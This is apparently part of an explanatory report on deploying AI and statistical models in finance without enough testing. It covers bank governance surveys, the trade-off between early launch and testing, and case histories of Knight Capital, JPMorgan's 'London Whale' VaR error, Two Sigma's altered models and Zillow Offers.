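Suppose a bank forgoes $6 million in earnings by delaying its loan model for three months of testing. The bank discovers that the model badly misjudges people with foreign salaries, and fixes it. Its accounts will show the forgone earnings but not the loss it avoided, so a manager who launched on time would appear to have made the bank $6 million more.

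Savings from AI, by contrast, make good announcements. Technology Record quotes a Microsoft executive's claim that an AI agent at the American bank Wells Fargo cut internal response times from 10 minutes to 30 seconds. In *Banking insights* (2026), a survey by the consultancy Grant Thornton, 62 per cent of banks reported greater efficiency from AI, while only 32 per cent reported higher revenue.

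But firms often can't find these savings in their overall results. In PwC's survey, 77 per cent of executives said that most of their AI investments had produced no measurable return. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 55 per cent of financial firms, and 76 per cent of large institutions, had difficulty measuring the value of AI. Managers may therefore overestimate g. If the system in the example really earns $1 million a month, an early launch brings in only $3 million, and even someone who bears half the loss should test first.

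Most of the executives PwC surveyed wanted to move faster with AI, even though it had mostly not produced a measurable return. Fear of competitors seems to explain this better than a calculation of profit, although some firms may be investing for later returns.

### Years without a failure

When a shortcut usually works, firms come to see it as safe. Suppose a firm skips the tests on 20 launches, each with a 2 per cent chance of disaster. There is a two-in-three chance that none of them goes wrong. If none does, the firm will have earned $120 million by launching early, and anyone who wants to test the next system will have to argue against that record. The record won't show that the expected loss over the 20 launches was $200 million.

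The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers and managers gradually came to treat damage to the seals in the booster rockets as an acceptable risk because earlier flights with such damage had ended safely. In 1986, a seal failed and killed the crew.

The same thing could happen with financial models. Up to September 2007, almost none of S&P's AAA mortgage securities had defaulted, which gave people little reason to demand a harsher test. But the bank surveys described here do not measure how a clean record affects launch decisions, so for AI in finance this explanation rests on arithmetic and analogy.

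### Reviewers who cannot keep up

A firm may intend to test everything and still fall behind. Suppose a bank has five reviewers who each work eight hours a day and spend half an hour on every software change. Together they can check 80 changes a day. If programmers who use AI produce 160 a day, the bank must hire five more reviewers, let a queue build up or cut each check to 15 minutes. A reviewer with only 15 minutes will probably drop the unusual conditions first, because she has to imagine them before she can test for them.

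Software engineering is the most mature use of AI among the financial firms in the Cambridge survey, and 42 per cent have fully deployed it. The centre concludes that the amount and speed of AI-written code make manual review increasingly ineffective, but it surveyed adoption and opinions and did not count the faults that reviewers missed. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, similarly reported that people in the industry told the Bank of England their validation methods were under strain.

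Compliance teams may have the same difficulty. The compliance software company Zango interviewed 27 senior leaders from firms such as Lloyds, Santander and Revolut. City AM's *AI could trigger a PPI level scandal in 'two weeks'* quotes one head of compliance, who compared AI with payment protection insurance, which British banks sold to millions of customers it did not suit. That scandal cost £38 billion and built up over two decades, but the head of compliance warned that it "could happen in two weeks with AI". This is one unnamed person's prediction, and Zango, which published it, sells software meant to address the problem.

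Long waits for review make testing look like the problem, but a bank can shorten them by hiring reviewers as well as by skipping tests. ModelOp, which sells AI governance software, found in 2025 that 56 per cent of the organisations it surveyed took six to 18 months to bring a generative AI project into use, and some 44 per cent called the governance process too slow. In the launch example, any delay of more than five months costs the bank more than the $10 million it would save. Part of the six to 18 months must go on building the system, though.

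Firms also leave testing to their suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is based on a survey of 196 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly important. For systems built in-house, 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24 per cent did so for systems they bought. Most relied instead on the supplier's assurances and the contract. A supplier may have tested its product thoroughly but never on an applicant like the ship's engineer, and it will usually bear little of the bank's loss.

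### What banks say about their controls

In October 2026, the research firm FT Longitude and the software companies SAS and Microsoft published a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. IT-Online reports that only 18 per cent of the banks had fully working governance built into their use of AI, only 19 per cent monitored models in real time for drifting behaviour, and 42 per cent had no defined kill switch. At 92 per cent of the banks, at least one language model had been outside formal governance during development or use.

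About 63 per cent of the leaders would accept a "black box", a model whose decisions people can't easily explain, if it performed better than an explainable one. The question was hypothetical, so the figure doesn't measure how many banks use such models. A model can also be hard to explain and still be well tested.

SAS and Microsoft sell both AI and tools to control it, so they benefit if banks believe their controls lag behind their plans for AI. The figures may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to compare them with other surveys. Survey answers vary greatly depending on the question asked.

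| Source | What respondents reported | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| IT-Online, on the SAS and Microsoft survey | Fully working, embedded AI governance | 18 |
| Grant Thornton | Full confidence in their AI governance and controls | 18 |
| Moody's, on a survey with Risk.net | "Mature" governance of models in general | 52–67 |
| Lewis Silkin, on the UK regulators' survey | AI policies, principles or standards across the firm | 94 |

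These could all be true at once. Writing a policy is much easier than building it into daily work. The Moody's figures, which are lowest for commercial banks and highest for investment banks, cover conventional models that banks have governed for years. Moody's also sells help with managing model risk.

The Bank of England and the FCA have no product to sell, so their survey is the best check on the others. But firms have a reason to look well governed when they answer a regulator. Most of the detailed results also come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and Legal 500 notes that these firms do not represent the whole sector. Many firms reported human approval and a review before deployment, while fewer reported continued monitoring afterwards. This counts against the idea that most firms skip checks to launch sooner, although a review may not include tests on rare conditions.

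Headlines can exaggerate the gaps. The information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Kill switches were chosen by 34 per cent, and 38 per cent chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker added the two figures together for its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. But even a bank with excellent controls has a weakest area, so choosing kill switches doesn't mean a bank lacks them. Some banks without a kill switch might also have named another area where they were even less prepared.

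Banks also give AI less autonomy than talk of a race implies. In the UK survey, 80 per cent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent had given them broad autonomy. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 10 per cent of respondents said AI was making credit or risk decisions by itself on a large scale, though 76 per cent expected it to do so within five years. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

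These surveys cover policies, switches, committees and levels of confidence, but a bank could have all of them without ever having tested its loan model under recession conditions.

### Does the pressure cause failures?

Executives' statements that their firms must move faster are evidence of pressure, but they don't show its effects. The closest evidence of those effects comes from the FCA, which published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* adds that some firms had launched automated customer services without enough testing.

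The FCA's examples link early launches to trouble handling risks, but they do not show why those firms launched early, how common the problem was or how much money anyone lost. Pressure from a competitor might lead a firm to launch without proper governance, but the firm might also be badly run, and would then probably have had trouble even if it had launched later.

Experiments and field data on individuals offer some support. Time pressure made people less accurate in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and the Chinese loan officers who had fallen behind their colleagues tended to make less profitable decisions. Neither result applies directly to choosing a launch date, which is a different task that several people usually share over months.

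A proper test would compare similar systems whose launch dates differed for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a rival's unexpected announcement, and count their later failures. The surveys do not make this comparison. Case histories can trace the steps within one company, as with Knight Capital's hurried software release, Bank of America's staffing incentives or chatbots that companies later withdrew. But people write such histories mostly about failures and rarely investigate hurried launches that went well.

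### The case for launching early

Delay can harm customers as well as profits. While a bank tests a better fraud detector, thieves keep getting past the old one. An FCA executive, explaining why the regulator was investing in its own AI, put the cost of financial crime to the UK at about £15 billion a year. In the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the algorithm's loans defaulted less often than those of human underwriters, so a lender that waited another year to adopt it would have kept making worse loans. The proper comparison is with the firm's current process, which also makes mistakes and may not have been tested on a recession either.

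Some edge cases appear only in use, because developers can test only the conditions they think of. If a bank uses a new model on 100,000 real applications, it will see about ten examples of each kind of case that occurs once in 10,000, including kinds nobody had imagined. Three more months of testing before deployment might not reveal any of these cases.

A small launch can provide this information cheaply, but only if the bank can stop it in time. Suppose the bank in the example gives the system to 5 per cent of its customers for three months and earns $300,000. The possible loss also falls to 5 per cent of its original size, or $25 million, and a 2 per cent chance of losing that much gives an expected loss of $500,000. On those figures the small launch still loses money on average, because the gain has shrunk along with the loss. If staff notice the trouble and switch the system off after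 a fifth of the damage, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the launch makes money on average, even before counting the value of what the bank learns.

Some firms already test AI first or limit its use until they trust it more. Barclays, Lloyds and UBS have joined the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, in which firms try out AI under controlled conditions. Tangerine, a Canadian digital bank, told researchers from SAS and Microsoft that AI makes more than 90 per cent of decisions in areas such as retail credit. But it keeps people involved in high-risk lending until it has more confidence in the technology.

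The argument for deploying AI before testing it on rare conditions is strongest when mistakes come to light quickly and can be undone, as with an assistant that drafts letters for staff to check. It is much weaker for models that approve loans. A bank can stop approving loans immediately, but it cannot call back the money it has already lent, and it may take a year to learn which borrowers will default. A small launch in a good year also doesn't show how the model would perform in a recession.

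## What went wrong when trading and risk models were not properly tested?

The systems that caused trouble at Knight Capital, JPMorgan Chase and Two Sigma differed from the ones the firms thought they were running. None of them was a language model. Knight installed new trading software on seven servers but left old code on the eighth. JPMorgan approved a new risk model but calculated its results in spreadsheets, one of which contained a wrong formula. At Two Sigma, staff could change the settings of trading models after the firm had approved them.

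### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software, which followed fixed rules, bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

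The fault was years old. Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for exchanges and other trading venues. It might split an order for 1,000 shares into ten orders of 100, for example. One part of the router, known as Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the router once the customer's order was complete.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move, so it didn't discover that Power Peg would no longer stop.

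In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for the programme, intended to replace Power Peg, and reused a flag (a yes/no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. If the flag was set to "yes", a server with the new code would send the order to the programme, but a server with the old code would start Power Peg.

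The failure then unfolded in six steps:

1. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the router's eight servers over several days. A technician missed one server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed.
2. At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
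3. When flagged orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers had received all their shares.
4. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.
5. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening of the market but could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading.
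6. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

The sixth step was a reasonable guess, since undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault. It failed because the orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg.

The defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

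Much of the loss probably came from Knight's effect on prices. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A firm that buys that much pushes up the price it pays, then has to sell without its own buying to support the price. Knight built up the positions in 45 minutes, and closing them fixed the loss at $460 million, about 7 per cent of their value. Accounts of the case often leave out the second step and say that Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

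### Why no control stopped the router

Knight had several controls, but none could stop this error. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount.

The main risk-monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person had to remember them. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures.

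A separate control limited each order's price to within 9.5 per cent of the best price in the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

One of Knight's trading groups had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when their results breached a set limit. The router had nothing similar, although a very simple check would have been enough. Once the router has bought the 1,000 shares a customer ordered, it should stop sending orders for them. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

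Copying the code to a few servers at a time gave little of the protection of a staged release. The stock exchange's programme opened on 1 August, so the new code presumably had no real orders to process before that morning, when all eight servers began receiving them. Sending one small order through each server first would have shown that the eighth behaved differently.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to quote prices to the market on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A compliance review that year listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, but did not examine what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

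Neglect explains more of Knight's failure than haste does, though the short deadline may have made the technician's mistake more likely. The SEC had approved the exchange's programme only on 3 July, which left the industry four weeks, and Knight began installing its code three working days before the opening. But the SEC did not blame the deadline in its findings. Checking whether the eighth server had the new code would not have taken long, and other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing software. The untested code had also been on the servers for seven years before the deadline existed.

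The losses left Knight short of the capital that brokers must hold, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO. In October, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control their access to the market. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and its limits on trading.

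### How JPMorgan halved its reported risk

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. Other traders called the man behind them the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. People chose the trades, and a statistical model measured their risk.

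The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of trading days. For example, a daily VaR of $66 million can mean that the portfolio should lose more than that on about one day in 20, but it does not estimate how much more.

By January 2012 the investment office was above its VaR limit of $95 million. It could have sold some positions, but it was waiting for approval of a new model that would produce a lower figure. According to the *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase's own account of the losses, the bank temporarily raised the limit in anticipation of the new model and approved the model in late January. The reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put the office well within its limit even though it hadn't sold anything.

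JPMorgan's fuller report of January 2013 found some evidence that the pressure over the limit had led the reviewers to speed up their work, and said it may have made them more willing to overlook problems. The reviewers had seen at least one problem. The finance magazine CFO reported that an internal review found staff calculated the VaR on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone". The bank approved the model anyway and never upgraded its computer systems to automate the calculation.

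The people who ran the model were not independent. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of a US Senate investigation by the investment site Insider Monkey, quotes the finding that the model's developer also operated it and had built it at the request of the manager whose portfolio it measured. Staff entered important trading data by hand every day, and Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* adds that some of these figures were out of date.

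### The formula error

One spreadsheet contained a mistake that lowered the VaR, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) noted when the bank published its report. The spreadsheet was supposed to measure how much certain market rates had changed, relative to their average level:

change = (new rate − old rate) / average of the two rates.

Instead, it divided by their sum:

change = (new rate − old rate) / (new rate + old rate).

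Suppose a rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent. The correct calculation divides the difference, 1, by the average, 2.5, which gives 40 per cent. The spreadsheet divides by the sum, 5, which gives 20 per cent. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the spreadsheet's result is always half of what it should be. A model that uses these results will make the market look much calmer than it is.

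The reported VaR also fell by half, but the formula error may have caused only part of that drop, because the new model differed from the old one in other, deliberate ways. The bank could not say exactly how much the error had contributed, and was not sure that the error affected every instrument in the portfolio.

Anyone who tried the formula on two numbers by hand would have found the mistake. Comparing the portfolio's daily results with the model's estimates could also have raised suspicion, though more slowly. If losses should exceed VaR on one day in 20, a correct model should produce about three breaches in 60 trading days. If the true VaR is twice the reported one and returns follow a bell curve, there would be about 12 breaches. The difference should be clear within three months, but the traders built most of the position in about that time.

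### Warnings that people explained away

In the first three months of 2012, the face value of the credit derivatives portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion. Face value is not the amount at risk, but it shows how fast the traders were adding to their positions.

Several people at the bank had reason to doubt the low VaR. According to Project Finance International, an employee in another department noticed an error in the investment office's calculation. The office treated it as a one-off mistake rather than a reason to check the rest of the model. A second risk model, which covered much worse outcomes over a longer period, indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion. Insider Monkey notes that one of the office's senior risk managers dismissed this figure, which proved about right.

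The office's supervisors were poorly placed to object. CFO reports that the office's risk committee seldom met and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The chief risk officer, appointed in early 2012, was still learning the job while the positions grew.

The bank's controls also failed to measure losses that had already occurred. A separate group was supposed to check the values that traders put on their positions, but the SEC found that the full first-quarter losses went undetected partly because controls were ineffective. Senior managers therefore saw risk and loss figures that were both too low, and each would have made the other more believable.

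The office's head restricted trading on 23 March, but the losses continued because the bank still held positions too large to sell quickly without moving the market against itself. On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter and went back to its old VaR model. As the bank tried to reduce its risk, the loss grew to nearly $6 billion by the SEC's count and at least $6.2 billion by the Senate's. A kill switch can stop a trader or program from adding to a position, as it could have at Knight, but the firm may still lose a great deal getting rid of what it already holds.

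In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, called the way the bank had introduced the VaR model "shocking" and "absolutely unacceptable".

### Would a correct VaR have prevented the loss?

A correct VaR would not have predicted a loss of $6 billion. Even the old model's figure of $132 million was only about 2% of the eventual loss, because VaR estimates the loss on a single, fairly ordinary bad day and the bank lost money over several months. VaR also relies on the bank being able to sell its positions near the current price, which it could not do with a portfolio this large.

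With the correct VaR of $132 million and a limit of $95 million, the traders would have had to reduce their positions or ask senior managers for permission to keep them, but the new model's figure of $66 million allowed them to add more. The new model was harmful mainly because it meant that no one had to decide whether to allow the positions.

Managers had already raised the limit once and discounted other warnings, so they might have said yes even with the correct figure. The error therefore made a large loss more likely but not certain, and a bank without the error could have lost several billion dollars on the same trades.

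A measure that understates ordinary movements also makes large losses look rarer than they are. Ina Drew, who ran the investment office, described one day's loss as an event of eight standard deviations. Project Finance International points out that if returns followed a bell curve, a loss that large would occur about once in several trillion years, and compares her remark to one that Goldman Sachs's finance chief made about August 2007. If a model shows half of the true standard deviation, a loss of four standard deviations will look like one of eight. On the same bell curve, a loss of four standard deviations occurs about once in a century. Nobody has shown that Drew's figure arose in this way, but a manager who hears "eight standard deviations" should doubt the measurement before blaming bad luck.

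### Two Sigma's unlocked models

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that uses computer models to predict the prices of shares and other assets. In January 2025 the SEC found that by March 2019 employees had identified weaknesses in how the firm protected some of its models, but that the firm did not fix them until August 2023. The main weakness, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), was that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of the models' parameters.

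A parameter is a number that controls how a model behaves, such as the weight it gives to last week's price. Changing one can effectively create a different model without changing its code. Two Sigma reviewed models before using them, but anyone with access to the database that held the parameters could change what a model did after it had passed review.

The SEC found that one Two Sigma employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models between November 2021 and August 2023. The changes led the firm to make trades for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. As a result, some funds earned over $400 million more, and other clients' accounts earned about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The case also covered the firm's agreements with departing employees, which the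 SEC said broke a rule that protects whistleblowers.

In September 2025 the SEC brought civil charges against the former employee, Jian Wu. Its announcement, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), alleges that he altered at least 14 models so that their forecasts largely copied those of other Two Sigma models, while telling the firm they were unique.

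Copied forecasts are harmful even if the original is good. Suppose a fund averages four forecasts of a share's return, each of which is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by 10/√4 = 5 points. Now suppose three of the four are secretly the same forecast. The fund is giving it three quarters of the weight, and the typical error becomes

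10 × √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 7.9 points.

The fund would also bet more than it intended on the copied forecast. This fits the SEC's allegation that the changes altered the amounts, concentrations and frequency of Two Sigma's trades.

Federal prosecutors charged Wu with fraud and money laundering on the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. If so, both the review before launch and the protection afterwards were unreliable. Prosecutors say that the firm paid him about $23 million for a year because of these models, and that he made more changes to hide the earlier ones when the firm discovered them. Two Sigma dismissed him in 2024. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, which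 no court had tested.

Wu has denied responsibility. In a December 2023 court filing quoted by ThinkAdvisor, he blamed any losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and risky investment decisions. He said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. Wu and the SEC disagree about whether he committed fraud, but the SEC also said in its case against the firm that the controls were weak. If unapproved changes were common, looking only for a dishonest employee would have missed part of the problem, because well-meaning researchers could also have made models behave differently from the approved versions.

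Two Sigma had more than two and a half years to act between the warning and the first alleged change. Of the three cases, it is the clearest example of a firm knowing about a fault and not fixing it. The public findings give no good reason for the delay. An open database makes researchers' daily work easier, and the firm may have seen no loss from it until November 2021, so fixing it could have looked like extra work with no benefit.

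Clients as a whole had a net gain of at least $235 million, but those who lost $165 million had no share in the other clients' gains. Nobody had decided to take the risk behind these gains and losses. With slightly different market movements, the same changes could have cost far more.

### Comparing the three failures

| | Knight Capital | JPMorgan | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Fixed rules | Statistical model | Price-forecasting models |
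| What the firm thought it was running | New code on eight servers | The risk model it had approved | The trading models it had approved |
| What it was running | Old code on one server | Spreadsheets with a wrong formula | Models with altered parameters |
| Who had a warning | Staff who received 97 emails | Model reviewers and risk managers | Employees who reported the weakness by 2019 |
| Who lost money | The firm, over $460 million | The bank, about $6.2 billion | Some clients, about $165 million, which the firm repaid |

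Knight's failure came from an untested edge case, in which a flagged order reached a server with the old code. This had never happened before, so no record of past trading could have included it. Knight could still have foreseen it, because its own programmers had chosen to reuse the flag. The new code worked, so testing it more thoroughly would not have helped.

JPMorgan's trust in the VaR figure was overreliance because staff could have found the mistake in the spreadsheet, and an employee in another department did find an error. Automation bias only partly explains it. The traders and their managers also wanted a lower figure, which the new model provided, and people tend to check results they dislike more carefully than results that suit them. If the new model had doubled the VaR, the investment office would probably have checked the spreadsheets closely.

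That makes the case different from the experiments with puzzles and chatbots, where participants had no reason to prefer the wrong answer. Training people to be more sceptical of software would do little for a department that gains from believing it. The remedy would have to come from someone with no stake in the result, but the VaR model's developer, its operator and the manager who requested it all belonged to the same office.

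Two Sigma had no one who would get the database locked, even though the fault was known. Finding it did not require better tests or more sceptical users.

The labels overlap. Knight also ignored warnings, although these were unread emails, which are much weaker warnings than a report from an employee who understands the problem. JPMorgan knew that its spreadsheets were prone to error, so its failure was partly a known fault too. The amounts lost are a poor guide to how serious each fault was. Knight missed a single server, and the error nearly destroyed the firm because the router could trade thousands of times a second while people were still trying to understand the problem. JPMorgan's losses built up over months, and people could have intervened on any day.

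These three case histories can't show how common such failures are. No court has tested the documents, which are either settlements or a bank's investigation of itself. They are probably reliable on the technical sequence of events, because the firms had detailed logs and little to gain from disputing them. They are less reliable on motives, such as how much pressure the reviewers at JPMorgan felt.

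### Has AI caused a trading loss since 2025?

No regulator or company appears to have officially attributed a significant trading loss in 2025 or 2026 to a machine learning model or an AI agent. Two Sigma's penalty dates from 2025, but the trading took place from 2021 to 2023. The official accounts describe its models as price-forecasting algorithms and do not specify whether they used machine learning. They attribute the problem to changes to the models and weak protection, not to a model's own mistake.

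This is only partly reassuring, because official accounts take a long time. The SEC published its orders 14 months after Knight's trading loss, 16 months after JPMorgan disclosed its loss and 17 months after Two Sigma fixed its database. At that pace, the official explanation of a loss in the summer of 2026 would appear in late 2027. Firms also have no general duty to explain what kind of software caused a loss, and private funds can keep all but the largest losses secret.

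Regulators also tend to describe a failure in terms of the missing control. The SEC charged Knight over inadequate safeguards rather than bad code. If an AI agent made a similar mistake, the regulator's order might focus on limits and supervision, and mention the agent only when describing what happened.

The UK regulators' survey found that financial firms give AI agents little autonomy, which may also explain the absence of cases. A lack of cases under those conditions is weak evidence about what would happen if agents had more autonomy.

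Some of the older failures could happen in much the same way with newer systems. A bank might validate a language model that summarises company news for its traders, after which the supplier updates the model or an employee rewrites its instructions. The bank would then be relying on a system it had not tested, as Two Sigma was. An AI agent that can use other programs might run one that the bank retired years ago but never removed, as Knight's orders triggered Power Peg. An AI system could also produce a confidently worded risk estimate that is wrong in a way that suits the bank, as JPMorgan's VaR was.

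Some of these faults would be harder to find in newer systems. A technician could have found the problem at Knight by comparing the files on its eight servers, and anyone who read the formula in JPMorgan's spreadsheet could have seen the error. A machine learning model may have millions of parameters, and nobody can find a wrong one by reading them. A firm can still record which version it tested and check that the same version is running, which would have exposed the problem at Knight and at Two Sigma. This check would not have helped JPMorgan, because every copy of the spreadsheet could have contained the same wrong formula.

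## What went wrong in house buying, lending, crime monitoring and customer service?

Zillow bought thousands of houses for more than it could resell them for. Bank of America failed to investigate many suspicious customers because of a scoring rule, even though its own tests had exposed the problem. Wells Fargo refused help to hundreds of struggling homeowners because a calculation included an inflated fee. Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut call-centre jobs it still needed. Zillow's price estimates relied on machine learning, while Bank of America and Wells Fargo used conventional software. The customer service cases involve chatbots and voice bots, some built on language models.

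### How Zillow turned forecasts into houses

Zillow, an American property website, had published automatic estimates of house values for years before it began buying houses itself in 2018. Through a service called Zillow Offers, an owner could ask for a cash offer online. Software estimated what the house would sell for, staff assessed its condition, and Zillow made an offer. It then renovated the houses it bought and tried to resell them within months. In simplified form,

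offer = expected resale price − repairs − costs of holding and selling − target profit.

Suppose Zillow expects to resell a house for $420,000 and allows $12,000 for repairs, $20,000 for other costs and $8,000 for profit. It offers $380,000. If the house sells for 2 per cent less than expected, Zillow makes no profit. If it sells for 7 per cent less, Zillow loses about $21,000.

The software therefore had to predict the housing market accurately several months ahead, as well as value each house accurately. Errors on individual houses largely cancel out. If each estimate is typically wrong by 5 per cent and the errors are independent, the average error over 1,000 houses is typically less than 0.2 per cent. But if the whole market grows by 4 percentage points less than expected, Zillow overpays for all 1,000, and buying more houses increases the loss.

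American house prices were still rising in 2021, but the market slowed during the summer. Fortune (2021) reported that sales of houses priced below $250,000 were unchanged from a year earlier in May but down 23 per cent in September. Zillow could lose money even if prices did not fall, because an offer that assumes 5 per cent growth before resale is too high if prices grow by only 1 per cent.

### Why the wrong owners said yes

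Owners know things about their houses that no database contains. Suppose Zillow's software values ten houses at $400,000 each. Five are really worth $420,000 because they are unusually quiet and sunny, and five are worth $380,000 because of damp or a noisy neighbour. The valuations are right on average, but if Zillow offers $400,000 for each house, only the owners of the five worse ones have reason to accept, so Zillow overpays by $20,000 for each house it buys.

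Economists call this adverse selection. A test on all recent house sales would not reveal it, because the houses whose owners accept an offer differ from houses in general. Competition makes it worse, because an owner with offers from three companies will usually take the highest, which is likely to come from the company that has overestimated the house's value the most.

Adverse selection can also happen across a whole city when the market turns. While prices are rising faster than the software expects, owners can get more elsewhere and reject Zillow's offers. When growth slows, the same offers look generous and more owners accept. A company whose forecasts lag behind the market therefore tends to buy the most houses when it is paying too much for them. Zillow's published results do not show how much of its loss came from adverse selection and how much from the general slowdown.

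### Three houses bought for each one sold

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow's managers, who feared falling behind its rival Opendoor, had also pushed to buy more homes and raised offers above the software's own figures. Shareholders later made similar claims in a lawsuit. If these accounts are right, some of the overpayment came from people who overrode the model to suit their targets, as rating agencies did when they enlarged the AAA tranches of CDOs.

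According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. By early November it held about 9,800. At its third-quarter pace, it would have needed nearly ten months to sell them all, but ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found prices too hard to forecast more than about six months ahead.

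In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy houses for the rest of the year. *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (National Mortgage Professional, 2021) recounts that the company blamed a backlog of renovations and limits on its operating capacity. Two weeks later, Zillow closed the home-buying business and blamed its price forecasts instead. Both explanations can be true, although the change looks suspicious. If a house waits three months for renovation, Zillow has to predict its resale price three months further ahead.

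Zillow Group (2021) reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down averaged about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 houses it bought. Zillow was trying to sell 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each, so the write-down per house was equivalent to roughly 8 per cent of a typical price.

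Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet bought but had presumably already agreed to buy. Stopping new offers in October did not cancel those agreements, just as JPMorgan could not escape its losses by telling traders to stop. About 1,600 of Zillow's more than 6,400 employees, or a quarter, lost their jobs because of the closure.

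### A bad model or bad management?

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". He also said that expanding the business further would have made the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. By this account, nobody could have forecast prices well enough, and Zillow was right to stop once it realised this.

Opendoor's results in the same quarter count against that explanation. It bought about 15,000 houses, more than Zillow did, and reported no comparable write-down, so either its forecasts were better or it used them more cautiously. But Opendoor lost more than $900 million in the third quarter of 2022, after a sharp rise in interest rates cooled the market. Perhaps it could handle the first slowdown but not the bigger one that followed, in which case Barton was partly right about the business as a whole.

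The number of houses Zillow's managers chose to buy determined how much a forecasting error could cost. If the company had overpaid by an average of $31,000 on 1,000 houses, it would have lost $31 million, which it could have absorbed while it improved the software. Instead, it bought nearly 10,000 houses in a single quarter. It had been buying houses for only three years, during which prices mostly rose, so its record contained little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be when growth slowed.

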